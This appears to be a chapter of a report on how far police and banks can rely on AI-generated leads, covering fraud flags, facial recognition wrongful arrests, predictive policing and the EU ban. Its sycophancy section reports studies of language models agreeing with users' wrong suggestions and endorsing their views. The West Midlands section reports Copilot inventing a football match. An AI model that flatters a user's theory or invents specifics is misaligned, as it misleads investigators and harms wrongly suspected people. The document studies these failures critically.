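| The system's flags | 900 | 9,999 | 8 per cent |
| After a reviewer who passes 5 per cent of the false flags | 810 | about 500 | 62 per cent |
| After a reviewer whom the model's account sways into passing half of them | 810 | about 5,000 | 14 per cent |

The two reviewers recognise criminals equally well, and either could truthfully say that a person had checked every case. But the first is 18 times as likely to pass on a true flag as a false one (90 ÷ 5), while the second is only 1.8 times as likely (90 ÷ 50). A reviewer who approved every flag would not make the flags any more reliable.

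### Why the check has to be independent

The 5 per cent in this example is harder to achieve than it looks, because the innocent customers the system flags are the ones who look most like criminals. A reviewer who studies the same payments after reading that they suggest a mule account will tend to be misled by the same things that misled the system. A heating supplier's invoice gives the reviewer information the system did not have, and can show why the money moved.

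Asking a second model to check the first is a weak substitute for new evidence. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, planted errors in answers about US company filings and asked a language model to detect them. It missed 7 per cent of the wrong numbers, but 26 per cent of the unsupported inferences and 38 per cent of the reasoning errors. Such a check would often catch a £2,000 payment misreported as £20,000, but would be less reliable at catching an unsupported inference that a quick payment was criminal. An improved version was 96 per cent accurate overall at telling false answers from true ones, but it compared each answer with the correct one, which no bank has when it investigates a customer.

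OCBC's results are hard to interpret because the analysts' checks were not independent of the model. The share of alerts that analysts confirmed rose from 61 per cent under the old rules to 89 per cent with the new system. Much of this may be a real improvement, but the analysts could see the model's account when they decided, so some of the rise could come from its persuasiveness. Their decisions are also used to train the scoring system, so wrongly confirming a customer as a mule can lead it to flag similar people. The scores also take into account a customer's links to people the bank has already reported, so one mistaken report can make that person's friends and relatives look more suspicious.

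A bank could instead ask the analyst to examine the payments and record an opinion before reading the model's explanation. It could also test its reviewers by including accounts it knows to be innocent, each with a persuasive explanation from the model, and counting how many they escalate. Huyut's experiment shows the value of comparing the model with a method that works differently. The date rule was too simple to replace the models, but the error came to light because everyone knew what the rule should have done.

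At the pace of OCBC's three analysts, independent review of the 10,899 flags in the example would take about two years. A bank might therefore reserve the full procedure for customers it is about to report, though it would also need to sample the cleared alerts.

### What a weak flag can justify

Supporters of these systems can fairly reply that a flagged account's 8 per cent chance of being criminal, or about 1 in 12, is far higher than the 1 in 10,000 chance for an account picked at random. The bank can find 900 of the 1,000 criminal accounts by examining fewer than 11,000 of its 10 million. If examining an account means that an analyst spends half an hour on records the bank already holds, the harm to each innocent customer is small.

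The reply does not apply to freezing accounts or arresting people. If the bank froze every flagged account, 9,999 innocent customers could lose access to their wages and rent money to stop 900 criminals. Even after the better reviewer had screened the flags, nearly four in ten of the remaining customers would be innocent. Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm by demanding money from benefit recipients on the basis of averaged income data, which was a reason to investigate further but did not establish that they owed anything.

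A suspicious activity report can have serious effects before anyone has investigated further. In Britain, a bank that suspects a payment involves the proceeds of crime can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to make it. The bank may have to hold the money for seven working days while it waits, and for another 31 days if the agency refuses. Banks can also close the accounts of customers they consider risky. From July 2027, as Huyut notes, an EU regulation will require meaningful human intervention when AI contributes to a decision to refuse or drop a customer. The customer will be able to obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, but these rights will not cover the suspicious activity report itself.

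Since the customer cannot correct the report, the bank should tell the investigator how reliable it is. The bank could state whether a model flagged the customer or wrote the narrative, what the analyst checked independently, and what share of similar flags later proved correct. An investigator who knows that 1 in 12 similar flags proved correct has a reason to look for the heating supplier's invoice before asking for a warrant.

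## Whether investigators check leads: the record of facial recognition

Investigators may not test a lead even when they are told it is weak. For years, facial recognition results given to US police have often carried a notice that the match is only a lead and that officers must confirm it by other means. Facial recognition therefore provides the longest record of what police do when told to treat a result only as a lead.

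### What a face search returns

A search starts with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that often comes from a security camera. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) explains that the software turns the face into a numerical template and compares it with templates made from photographs of known people, such as mugshots or driving licence pictures. It gives each comparison a similarity score and lists the highest-scoring candidates, usually in order.

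The scores measure resemblance, not the chance that a candidate is the right person. Michael King, a biometrics expert whose views appear in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), explained that police may set a low threshold so that the list is always full. If the database has no photograph of the culprit, every name on the list is wrong, but the list looks the same as any other.

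In the *Miles* case, police investigating a fatal shooting in Jersey City ran a photograph from an Instagram profile through facial recognition. One search ranked Tybear Miles eighth out of ten candidates. In another, the top five results were all pictures of him. The officer's report described the result as "a positive match", a phrase that gives no indication that seven candidates ranked above him in one of the searches.

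### Why a second look at the face adds so little

Suppose police search a database of a million people for a shoplifter who isn't in it, and the software returns the man who looks most like him. An officer compares the two pictures and agrees that they look alike. This only repeats the software's test, because the software selected the man for that likeness. The officer still hasn't found out where the man was on the day of the theft.

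People are also bad at this task. In 2015 the psychologist David White and colleagues asked people to find the right face, if it was there, in lists of candidates produced by passport software. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, although trained facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points.

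A witness line-up can fail for the same reason. Police show the witness a photograph of the suspect among photographs of other people, called fillers. If police suspect him because his car was outside the shop, a witness who picks him out adds new information. But if software chose him from a million faces by appearance, he will probably resemble the culprit more than the fillers do, and an honest witness may well pick him even if he is innocent. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, link tainted line-ups to the wrongful arrests of at least seven people.

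The case file may then list a software match, an officer's comparison and a witness's identification, all based on the same resemblance. Agreement adds little evidence if the checker is likely to make the same mistake, as with the bank reviewer who reads the model's explanation first.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Software wrongly flagged Robert Williams's driving licence photograph as a likely match for the man on the security video, according to Insurance Journal's *Detroit to Pay $300K to Man Wrongfully Accused of Shoplifting* (2024). Police then showed a photo line-up to a security contractor for the shop, who had seen the thief only on the video. She picked out Williams.

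Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* recounts that police arrested Williams in January 2020 outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours in an overcrowded, dirty cell. When detectives showed him a still from the video, he held it beside his face to show that he was not the man pictured. Prosecutors dropped the case. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face match.

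Williams sued in 2021. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, and that the city had no policy on facial recognition at the time. Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 without admitting liability. It also accepted the detailed rules in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), several of which would have changed Williams's case.

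| Stage | Rule | Effect in Williams's case |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Police may search only in cases of robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion | No search over a shoplifting |
| Line-up | Police need an independent and reliable reason for it besides the match, and may show it only to an eyewitness | No line-up for a contractor who had seen only the video |
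| Arrest | A match and a line-up identification are not enough, even together; police need further independent evidence | Police would have needed something like phone location data |
| Warrant | The application must include the report on the match, with its warnings and a description of the probe image's faults | The magistrate could have judged how weak the match was |

The officer running the line-up must not know which photograph shows the suspect, and must not tell the witness that software produced a lead. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each match. Their report must state how many other photographs of the candidate are in the database. If the database has six photographs of a man and the search returns only one, the match is more likely to be a chance resemblance. If prosecutors file charges, they must receive the report even when police do not plan to use the match as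 evidence.

Detroit also agreed to audit every arrest and arrest warrant that followed a face match between February 2017 and August 2023. Auditors had to record whether police had used a line-up and what independent evidence they had. If police had no independent evidence, the department had to tell the prosecutor, who could then tell the defence (ACLU, 2024). The audit clause does not require anyone to tell the arrested person directly. The court can enforce the settlement for four years.

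Three of the wrongful arrests on Yu and Wessler's list happened in Detroit, the last in February 2023. Stricter rules may explain the absence of later Detroit cases, but so few cases are known that it could also be chance. Indiana has since put a similar limit on arrests into state law.

### What police overlooked in the known cases

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler listed 14 people whom US police had wrongly arrested after relying on false matches, beginning with Nijeer Parks in February 2019. The list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, the man suing a Kentucky detective, whose case brings the total to at least 15. ID Tech reports that prosecutors dropped the charges against him after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque.

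In many of these cases, an ordinary check would have raised doubts.

| Person arrested | Where police sought or arrested them | What did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, 2019 | Police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, 2019 | His arms were covered in tattoos |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant |
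| Trevis Williams | New York, 2025 | He was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect |
| Angela Lipps | North Dakota warrant, 2025 | She lived in Tennessee |

The case of Kimberlee Williams, of Oklahoma, shows how the origin of a lead can be lost as people pass it on. Someone impersonated customers at banks in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a security image to Crimedex, an e-mail list for police and private investigators. A member ran the image through facial recognition and replied with Williams's name.

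In a memo to Montgomery County police, quoted by the ACLU (2026), the investigator wrote that software had "suggested" Williams and that a comparison of photographs had "resulted in the identification". He did not say who had run the search or how. He told police in the other two counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery County case. His wording presented a resemblance found by a stranger as an identification, which in the other two counties also seemed to have support from another police investigation.

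The detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought that the two women looked alike. They did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland. She had never visited the state, and her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma. She spent six months in jail and lost her job. When a suspicious activity report includes a language model's inference, the record of where it came from could be lost in the same way.

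Jason Killinger's lawsuit says that the officer who arrested him in Reno, Nevada, testified in January 2026 that an arrest based on facial recognition required corroboration and that there had been none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer's warrant application did not mention that Dillon, who lived in Fort Myers, could not have been a "regular" at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, on the other side of the state.

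### Fifteen police departments, but no error rate

In January 2025 the Washington Post reported on 75 police departments that used facial recognition, 40 of which had shared records of cases that led to arrests. According to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*, 17 of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23 departments, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime.

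The newspaper's Online Journalism Awards entry, *Arrested by AI*, notes that most of these arrests went against the departments' own policies. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reports that in most cases police failed to gather basic information such as alibis and ignored contradictory evidence.

Fifteen of the 23 departments, or 65 per cent, broke the rule at least once by making an arrest without independent evidence. The figure does not measure what share of arrests lacked such evidence, because each department is counted once, whether it made one such arrest or fifty. Departments that keep detailed records and share them with reporters may also behave differently from the rest.

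The known wrongful arrests cannot provide an error rate either. The rate would be the number of innocent people arrested after a match divided by the number of all people arrested after a match, and nobody has counted either group. A wrongful arrest usually becomes known only if the person learns that police used facial recognition, can prove innocence and finds a lawyer or reporter. An innocent person who pleads guilty to a minor offence to get out of jail would not appear among the known cases. In an earlier investigation, which the ACLU's brief quotes, the Post obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in 15 states and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. Dividing the 14 known mistakes by the number of those investigations would combine different places and years and leave out undiscovered mistakes.

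The true number of wrongful arrests is therefore probably higher than 15, but the share of matches that led to one could still be small. Police in many departments skipped the check, often despite a written policy requiring it, and this is the evidence against the lead-only rule.

### What the courts have made police reveal

Francisco Arteaga, a robbery defendant in New Jersey, asked prosecutors for 13 items about the face search that had led police to him. The items included the software's error rates and source code, every edited copy of the probe image, the full list of candidates and the analyst's qualifications. A trial judge refused to order disclosure. In June 2023, the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State v. Arteaga* and ordered prosecutors to hand over the items.

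Miles then asked for the same 13, and the trial judge granted them all. The prosecution argued that facial recognition was merely an "investigatory tool" and was irrelevant because it would not feature at trial. In June 2026 the state's Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument, but also rejected any fixed checklist. Prosecutors had to identify the software, its version, its operator and its database, and supply published error rates. They also had to show how police had used the software, including the probe image, any edits and the other candidates. Miles could have the source code only if he later showed a particular need for it.

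The court said the defence needed the information to challenge the people who identified Miles, to question the quality of the investigation and to suggest that somebody else was guilty. No witness had named him as the gunman. The judges added that such basic information will usually be the minimum a fair trial requires.

The ruling answers a common argument against disclosing leads, at least in New Jersey, where defendants have unusually broad rights to see the prosecution's material. By analogy, a defendant whose name came from a language model could ask for the detective's prompts and any other names the model produced, but would not automatically receive the supplier's code.

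A case in Cleveland concerns what police must tell the judge who issues a warrant. On 14 February 2024 a camera recorded a man in a dark Adidas tracksuit shooting another man in the street and running back towards an apartment building. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera near the building saw a man go to a shop. His clothes, build, hair and walk were similar to the gunman's. The detectives sent stills from the shop's video to a regional intelligence centre, which searched for the man's face using Clearview AI, a facial recognition search engine. The search returned Qeyeon Tolbert as a likely match, and detectives learned that his parole address was an apartment in the building.

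According to the Ohio Court of Appeals in *State v. Tolbert* (2025), the detective wrote in the affidavit that police had "received an identification" through the centre. The affidavit did not mention facial recognition or the centre's warning that officers should treat results as leads and verify them independently. A judge issued the warrant, and police found a gun and a black Adidas tracksuit in the apartment.

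In January 2025 the trial judge excluded everything found in the search, comparing the match to a tip from an anonymous informant whose own source had called it unreliable. The appeal court reversed that ruling in September but did not approve the affidavit. It sent the case back because the trial judge had not made the findings that *Franks v. Delaware* requires about false statements and the rest of the affidavit. The state later appealed a second time, and in April 2026 the ACLU and other groups filed a brief asking the appeal court to uphold the exclusion.

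Tolbert's case is less one-sided than the wrongful arrests. The match was not the only evidence, because police also had video of the shooting and had watched a similar man enter the building. But the stills were of a shopper, so even a correct match could identify only the shopper. The claim that he was also the gunman depended on his clothes, build and walk. The defence also argued that video from the night of the shooting showed the gunman going into a different building.

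The appeal court also told the trial judge to consider an Ohio rule on hidden inferences. An officer may draw ordinary conclusions in an affidavit, but must disclose the facts behind a significant one so that the judge can test it. An inference is more significant if it bears directly on probable cause and if the reasoning behind it is complex. A language model's inference that two men planned a theft would be significant on both counts, so an Ohio officer who presented it as fact would risk having the warrant ruled invalid.

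### How well people catch a wrong AI answer

Researchers running an experiment know which answers are wrong, so they can measure the effect of wrong advice in a way that court cases do not allow. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors with training in AI to diagnose six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT that they could ignore. One group received only correct advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 85 per cent on average and the second 73 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

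Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it was right. In the first of three experiments, access to an accurate chatbot raised scores by 25 percentage points compared with having no chatbot, while access to a faulty one lowered them by 15. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it misled them. Time pressure did not explain the effect, and neither payment for right answers nor feedback removed it.

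Both experiments suggest that people who are free to reject an AI system's advice often fail to do so when it is wrong. Neither experiment studied detectives reading a suspect's messages. A detective may have days to think and colleagues who disagree, but probably also has a heavy caseload and no answer key. The doctors are the closer comparison because they were professionals working in their own field, but their trial was small.

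### Models that agree with the detective's theory

Police software may also reflect the detective's own suspicion. Thompson, in *Police AI and “Sycophancy”*, warns that new evidence tools "may tell cops exactly what they want to hear". In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found that a model's accuracy could fall by up to 27 per cent when a user suggested a wrong answer. The largest drop was in Llama 2, now an old model.

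Later models still tended to agree with their users. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 of them on questions about personal conduct and found that they endorsed the user's actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, agreeable answers made people more convinced that they were right. The participants also rated those answers as better, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to keep models agreeable. Advice about a quarrel is different from analysis of seized messages, but a detective who has a suspect in mind also brings an opinion to the conversation.

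Suppose a detective asks, "Which messages show that he planned the burglary?" The question assumes that he did, and the model may offer a message about tools as proof. Because the detective's suspicion was built into the question, the answer is not independent support for it, though it may seem to be. A colleague who does not know whom the detective suspects could ask the model what the messages show about the week in question, then ask separately for anything that points away from a burglary. If the answers change with the wording, the model's conclusion is unreliable.

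Face-search software cannot respond to a hint in this way, but an operator can edit the probe image and search again until a plausible suspect appears, so Arteaga asked for every edited copy.

### The football match that never took place

West Midlands Police provide the best-documented British case of officers failing to check an AI output. Before Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025, the force advised the local safety advisory group, which considers risks at public events. On 16 October, the group recommended that no Maccabi supporters should receive tickets. After public criticism, the group asked the force to put its evidence in writing so that it could reconsider.

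The written report of 24 October stated that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs on 6 January that an officer had found nothing in football intelligence systems and had then "basically Googled" for earlier matches. He said, "We do not use AI," but later wrote to the committee that the error came from Microsoft Copilot. If a search for earlier matches had found nothing, the question was much like the trap questions in Roig's tests, and Copilot gave a specific answer anyway.

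The false match did not cause the original recommendation, because it first appeared eight days later, according to the chief inspector of constabulary's *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). But the group intended to rely on the written report when it reconsidered the ban. Its chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it".

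The force had people whose job was to check such material. Cooke found that some of the information had bypassed the force's intelligence structure and that the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. The officer in charge of planning for the match wrote the report. Anyone involved could have checked the claim against a public list of West Ham's matches within minutes.

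Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies in the report, most of which exaggerated trouble involving Maccabi supporters at a match in Amsterdam in 2024. The force wrote that they had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river". Dutch police told inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The force also wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed. Dutch commanders put the figure at 1,200 and recalled telling the force about 5,000 officers at a different match, in Paris. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment, so a false item that fitted what the force expected was unlikely to attract suspicion.

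Cooke attributed only the West Ham error to Copilot. The following month, in a passage quoted by Roch Valley Radio, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee said that confidential evidence indicated that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and that senior officers had repeated them to the safety group and to MPs. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police used false information created by AI*, the committee found that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not initially told senior officers about it. It accepted that the senior officers had not intentionally misled MPs, but criticised the lack of "even basic due diligence", according to LBC.

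In its final report in September, the inspectorate recommended robust quality checks on all AI-assisted intelligence and risk assessments (Police Professional, *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*, 2026). The force has barred AI from similar intelligence work. The police complaints watchdog is investigating Guildford, who has left the force, and three other officers and staff for possible gross misconduct.

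### Why a message is easier to check than a face

Facial recognition is an imperfect guide to language models because officers check different things. An officer checking a language model's claim can open the cited message and read the original words, which do not depend on the model, while a candidate's photograph shows only the resemblance that put him on the list. The lead-only rule therefore has a much better chance of working for details that a language model fabricated or misread than for mistaken face matches.

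An experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) supports this advantage. In it, 308 people received a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations made participants rely more on the answers, whether they were right or wrong, but when the answers came with sources, participants relied less on the wrong ones. A police tool that links each claim to a message should therefore help more than one that only explains its reasoning. The links help only if somebody opens them, though, and the West Midlands case shows that people can fail to make even easier checks, such as looking up a football fixture.

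The advantage shrinks as the model's outputs depend more on inference. If a model names the man who sent the message about tools as a burglar, a detective who rereads the message learns only that it sounds suspicious, which is why the model picked it. The check is much like comparing two similar faces. Searching thousands of people's messages for suspects would be even more like facial recognition, because in a large enough archive some innocent person will have written something that fits almost any crime.

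## Predictive policing and the people it flagged

Unlike facial recognition, which suggests a name after a crime, predictive policing software is meant to help police act before one. Some of it forecasts where crime is likely, such as the blocks at risk of burglary during the next shift, and some scores people on their risk of committing or suffering violence. A wrong forecast about a place may waste a patrol or lead to needless stops, but a wrong score attaches to a named person and can stay in police files for years. A language model that searches an archive and names likely suspects is therefore closer to the software that scores people, although the clearest count of errors comes from a forecast about places.

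### Almost 24,000 forecasts for one small city

Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, subscribed to PredPol (later renamed Geolitica), software that produced about 80 crime forecasts a day. Each forecast was for one type of crime, in a box about 500 feet square, during a police shift of more than 11 hours. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 of these forecasts, from February to December 2018, with crimes reported to the police. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below 0.5 per cent. The rate was 0.6 per cent for forecasts of robberies and aggravated assaults, and 0.1 per cent for forecasts of burglaries.

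Plainfield officials said they never used the software to direct patrols. This makes the test more reliable, because a patrol might have deterred a crime and made a good forecast look wrong. The test's main weakness is that many victims never go to the police. But even if police heard of only two in five robberies and assaults, the true success rate for those crimes would probably be below 2 per cent.

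The forecasts had a low success rate but were still better than chance. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 470 boxes of the size used in the analysis. A box picked at random would have matched a robbery or aggravated assault about once in 2,000 forecasts, while the software's boxes did so about once in 180. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) is less favorable, calling the results "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". It also notes that officers already know where crime clusters. Odds of 1 in 180 might help a sergeant choose a patrol route, but they are no reason to suspect anyone who lives in the box.

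None of the 37 other police departments that The Markup asked could name an arrest that resulted from a forecast. There may have been none, or nobody may have recorded the connection. Jumana Musa, a representative of defence lawyers, says in The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) that prosecutors do not tell the defence about such forecasts. The National District Attorneys Association asked some of its members, and none had heard of a forecast featuring in a case.

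### How patrols create the records

Predictive policing software learns from police records, which depend partly on where officers have looked. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 100 drug offences a year, and each police patrol discovers five of them. For historical reasons, six patrols work in North and four in South, so police record 30 offences in North and 20 in South.

If the software divides next year's patrols in proportion to these records, it will again send six to North and four to South. The new records will again show 30 and 20, which will seem to confirm the split. If the police instead move one patrol each year to the district with more recorded crime, the gap widens.

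| Year | Patrols in North and South | Offences recorded | Offences committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 4 | 30 and 20 | 100 and 100 |
| 2 | 7 and 3 | 35 and 15 | 100 and 100 |
| 3 | 8 and 2 | 40 and 10 | 100 and 100 |
| 4 | 9 and 1 | 45 and 5 | 100 and 100 |

By the fourth year, North appears to have nine times as much crime as South, although only the patrols have changed.

Reports from the public weaken this feedback loop. If residents of each district also report 20 offences that patrols miss, the first year's records contain 50 offences for North and 40 for the other district. Dividing patrols in proportion to the previous year's records gives North about 5.6 patrols in the second year and 5.3 in the third, so the split moves towards equality. The loop is therefore most dangerous for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, and less dangerous for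 burglaries, which victims often report.

### Chicago's list of likely victims

In March 2013 the Chicago police gave district commanders the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people at high risk of being killed. The model behind it counted how many homicide victims each person had been arrested with, and how many victims had been arrested with someone else who had been arrested with that person. Headquarters staff then adjusted the list using their own intelligence.

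Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the list for the research organisation RAND. The police would not assign people to it at random, but many people with similar scores had been left off. The researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim, weighting it to resemble the listed people in age, arrest history and other respects. They followed both groups for a year.

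Being on the list had no measurable effect on a person's chance of being shot or killed. Of the city's 405 homicide victims that year, three were among the 426 people on the list. But people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting as similar people who were not on it. That figure is uncertain because it is based on nine arrests among the listed people and five in the comparison group.

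Commanders had received almost no guidance on how to protect the likely victims on the list. Police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked through it for possible suspects. Saunders and colleagues accept that the list may have helped police to find more perpetrators, but their study counted arrests, not convictions.

Later versions covered far more people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. Everyone arrested in the four years before the calculation received one, but a shooting victim whom police had never arrested did not. The inputs included the person's age at the latest arrest, arrests for violence or weapons, and the number of times the person had been shot or assaulted. One version also used drug arrests and gang affiliation.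 An arrest counted even if a court later acquitted the person.

The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so people who stayed out of trouble during that time kept their old scores. Officers had been writing scores into arrest reports since 2015, and the department sometimes sent prosecutors records that contained the scores. Senior police staff nevertheless told the inspectors that no outside agency had access to them.

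Officers also misunderstood the scores. One district commander estimated that about 95 per cent of the people with a score were gang members or associates, but police records identified only 16 per cent as confirmed members. The commander apparently assumed that a score meant gang involvement, but a person could get one after a single arrest for a minor offence. The department stopped using the models in November 2019.

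### Home visits in Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used scores to choose about 100 people it called "prolific offenders". According to the Institute for Justice, a law firm that represented four residents, people gained points for past crimes, for arrests that led to no conviction, for being a suspect, and even for appearing in five or more police reports as a victim or witness. Analysts made the final selection. The office did not tell people they were on the list, and they had no way to challenge it.

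Deputies repeatedly visited listed people and their families without a warrant, sometimes at night. When families did not cooperate, deputies fined them for tall grass or missing house numbers. They arrested Robert Jones, whose son was on the list, five times, and none of the charges led to a conviction. Analysts used what deputies learned on these visits to decide whom to target next, which created a feedback loop around individual households.

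The residents settled with the sheriff in December 2024 for $105,000. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) acknowledges that the visits went beyond the permission anyone has to knock on a door and interfered with family relationships. The sheriff made a court-enforceable promise not to bring back a similar programme. Wilson (2024), writing for the residents' lawyers in *Case Closed*, says the sheriff admitted violating the Constitution. But the sheriff denies liability in the agreement, and the judge had already found that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face. The case therefore requires this sheriff to stop using such a list to justify repeated visits without suspicion, but leaves open whether police may keep one.

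### A secret score at sentencing

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a different kind of score in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing a defendant with a group of similar people. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned the assessment when ruling out probation. The tool's maker, Northpointe, treated its scoring method as a trade secret.

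*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016) held that using the score had not denied Loomis due process. He could check the listed answers about his criminal history and argue that the score was wrong, even though he could not see how the tool weighed those answers. The sentencing judge also had other reasons for the sentence, and said that it would have been the same without the score.

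The court did limit how judges may use risk scores. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. Sentencing reports must warn judges that the tool's method is secret and that nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population. They must also say that research suggests the tool may rate too many minority offenders as high risk, and that its accuracy needs continued checking.

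A judge can learn from these warnings to be careful with the score, but not how far to discount it. A judge who knows that nobody has validated a tool locally still does not know how often it is wrong. A defendant would also struggle to disprove a judge's statement that the score made no difference. A detective could similarly claim that ordinary police work would have produced the same suspect without the model's lead.

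### The EU ban and its exception

The EU has gone further and banned some scores under its AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, published by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. It forbids using AI to predict whether a person will commit a criminal offence if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of their personal data. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

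The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* are not binding, but their examples show which practices the Act may prohibit.

| Use of AI | The Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Predicting terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Presumably banned |
| Scoring children partly on the risk levels of their siblings and friends | Likely to be banned |
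| Searching bank and communications data for potential human traffickers on behalf of police | Could be banned |
| Screening bank customers for money laundering, using the data the law specifies and with human checks | Allowed |
| Analysing the movements of two people already suspected of planning a robbery because of their online chats about buying weapons | Allowed |
| Forecasting burglaries by area | Allowed, unless the forecast feeds into a person's score |

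Chicago's first list resembles the example about children because it rated people by their connections to others. A police force could not avoid the ban by adding a token fact to such a score, because the guidelines require any additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful".

The ban covers predictions of offences, so it would not reach most questions about a seized phone, such as whether two men planned last Thursday's burglary. It is more relevant if police search an archive for people who seem likely to turn to fraud, because such a search may begin without any facts that link a particular person to a crime. Systems outside the ban may still have to meet the Act's other duties, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future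 of Privacy Forum reported that regulators had announced no enforcement action.

### The case for better forecasts

Defenders of predictive policing can fairly say that these early systems were crude. Chicago's first model used only two counts, and a lawyer for the Pasco residents called that county's system a "glorified Excel spreadsheet". Fortune (2016) reported that John Hollywood, who helped evaluate Chicago's list, blamed its failure more on how police carried out the programme than on the idea of prediction.

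Later versions may also have predicted better. Chicago's developers said that 29 per cent of the 400 people a later model ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months. Of the people on the first list, 0.7 per cent were killed within a year, but that is a much narrower outcome, so comparing the two figures does not show how much the model improved. The inspector general found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions two to five.

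The evidence is better for forecasts about places, though still mixed. Saunders and colleagues describe two field trials. In one, which the software's developers helped to write up, the software identified high-risk places better than police analysts did, and patrols based on its forecasts reduced crime. In the other, using forecasts did not reduce property crime any more than using ordinary maps of crime hot spots did.

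A forecast about a place can also lead to help that does not involve the police. In Newark, New Jersey, an analysis found that many aggravated assaults took place on vacant lots. Community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces, and a housing organisation used the data to choose sites for affordable homes. Whether a score helps or harms a person depends largely on what officers do with it. Pasco's sheriff's office said its programme connected past offenders with support and reduced crime, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024).

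### What a language model would inherit

A language model that searches police files would use records much like those behind the Chicago and Pasco scores. If a man appears in five reports as a witness, the model might describe him as "known to police", which makes him sound like an offender. Seized phones are also a skewed sample, because most belong to people police already suspected. A model that searches them will find more links among those people and their friends than among people whose phones police never took.

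The main difference is that a language model can cite the message behind its claim, which gives the person more to dispute than a bare score does. But a citation does not show everything that influenced the model. If the files also contained an old risk score or a note about a dropped arrest, either could have made the message look more suspicious without being cited.

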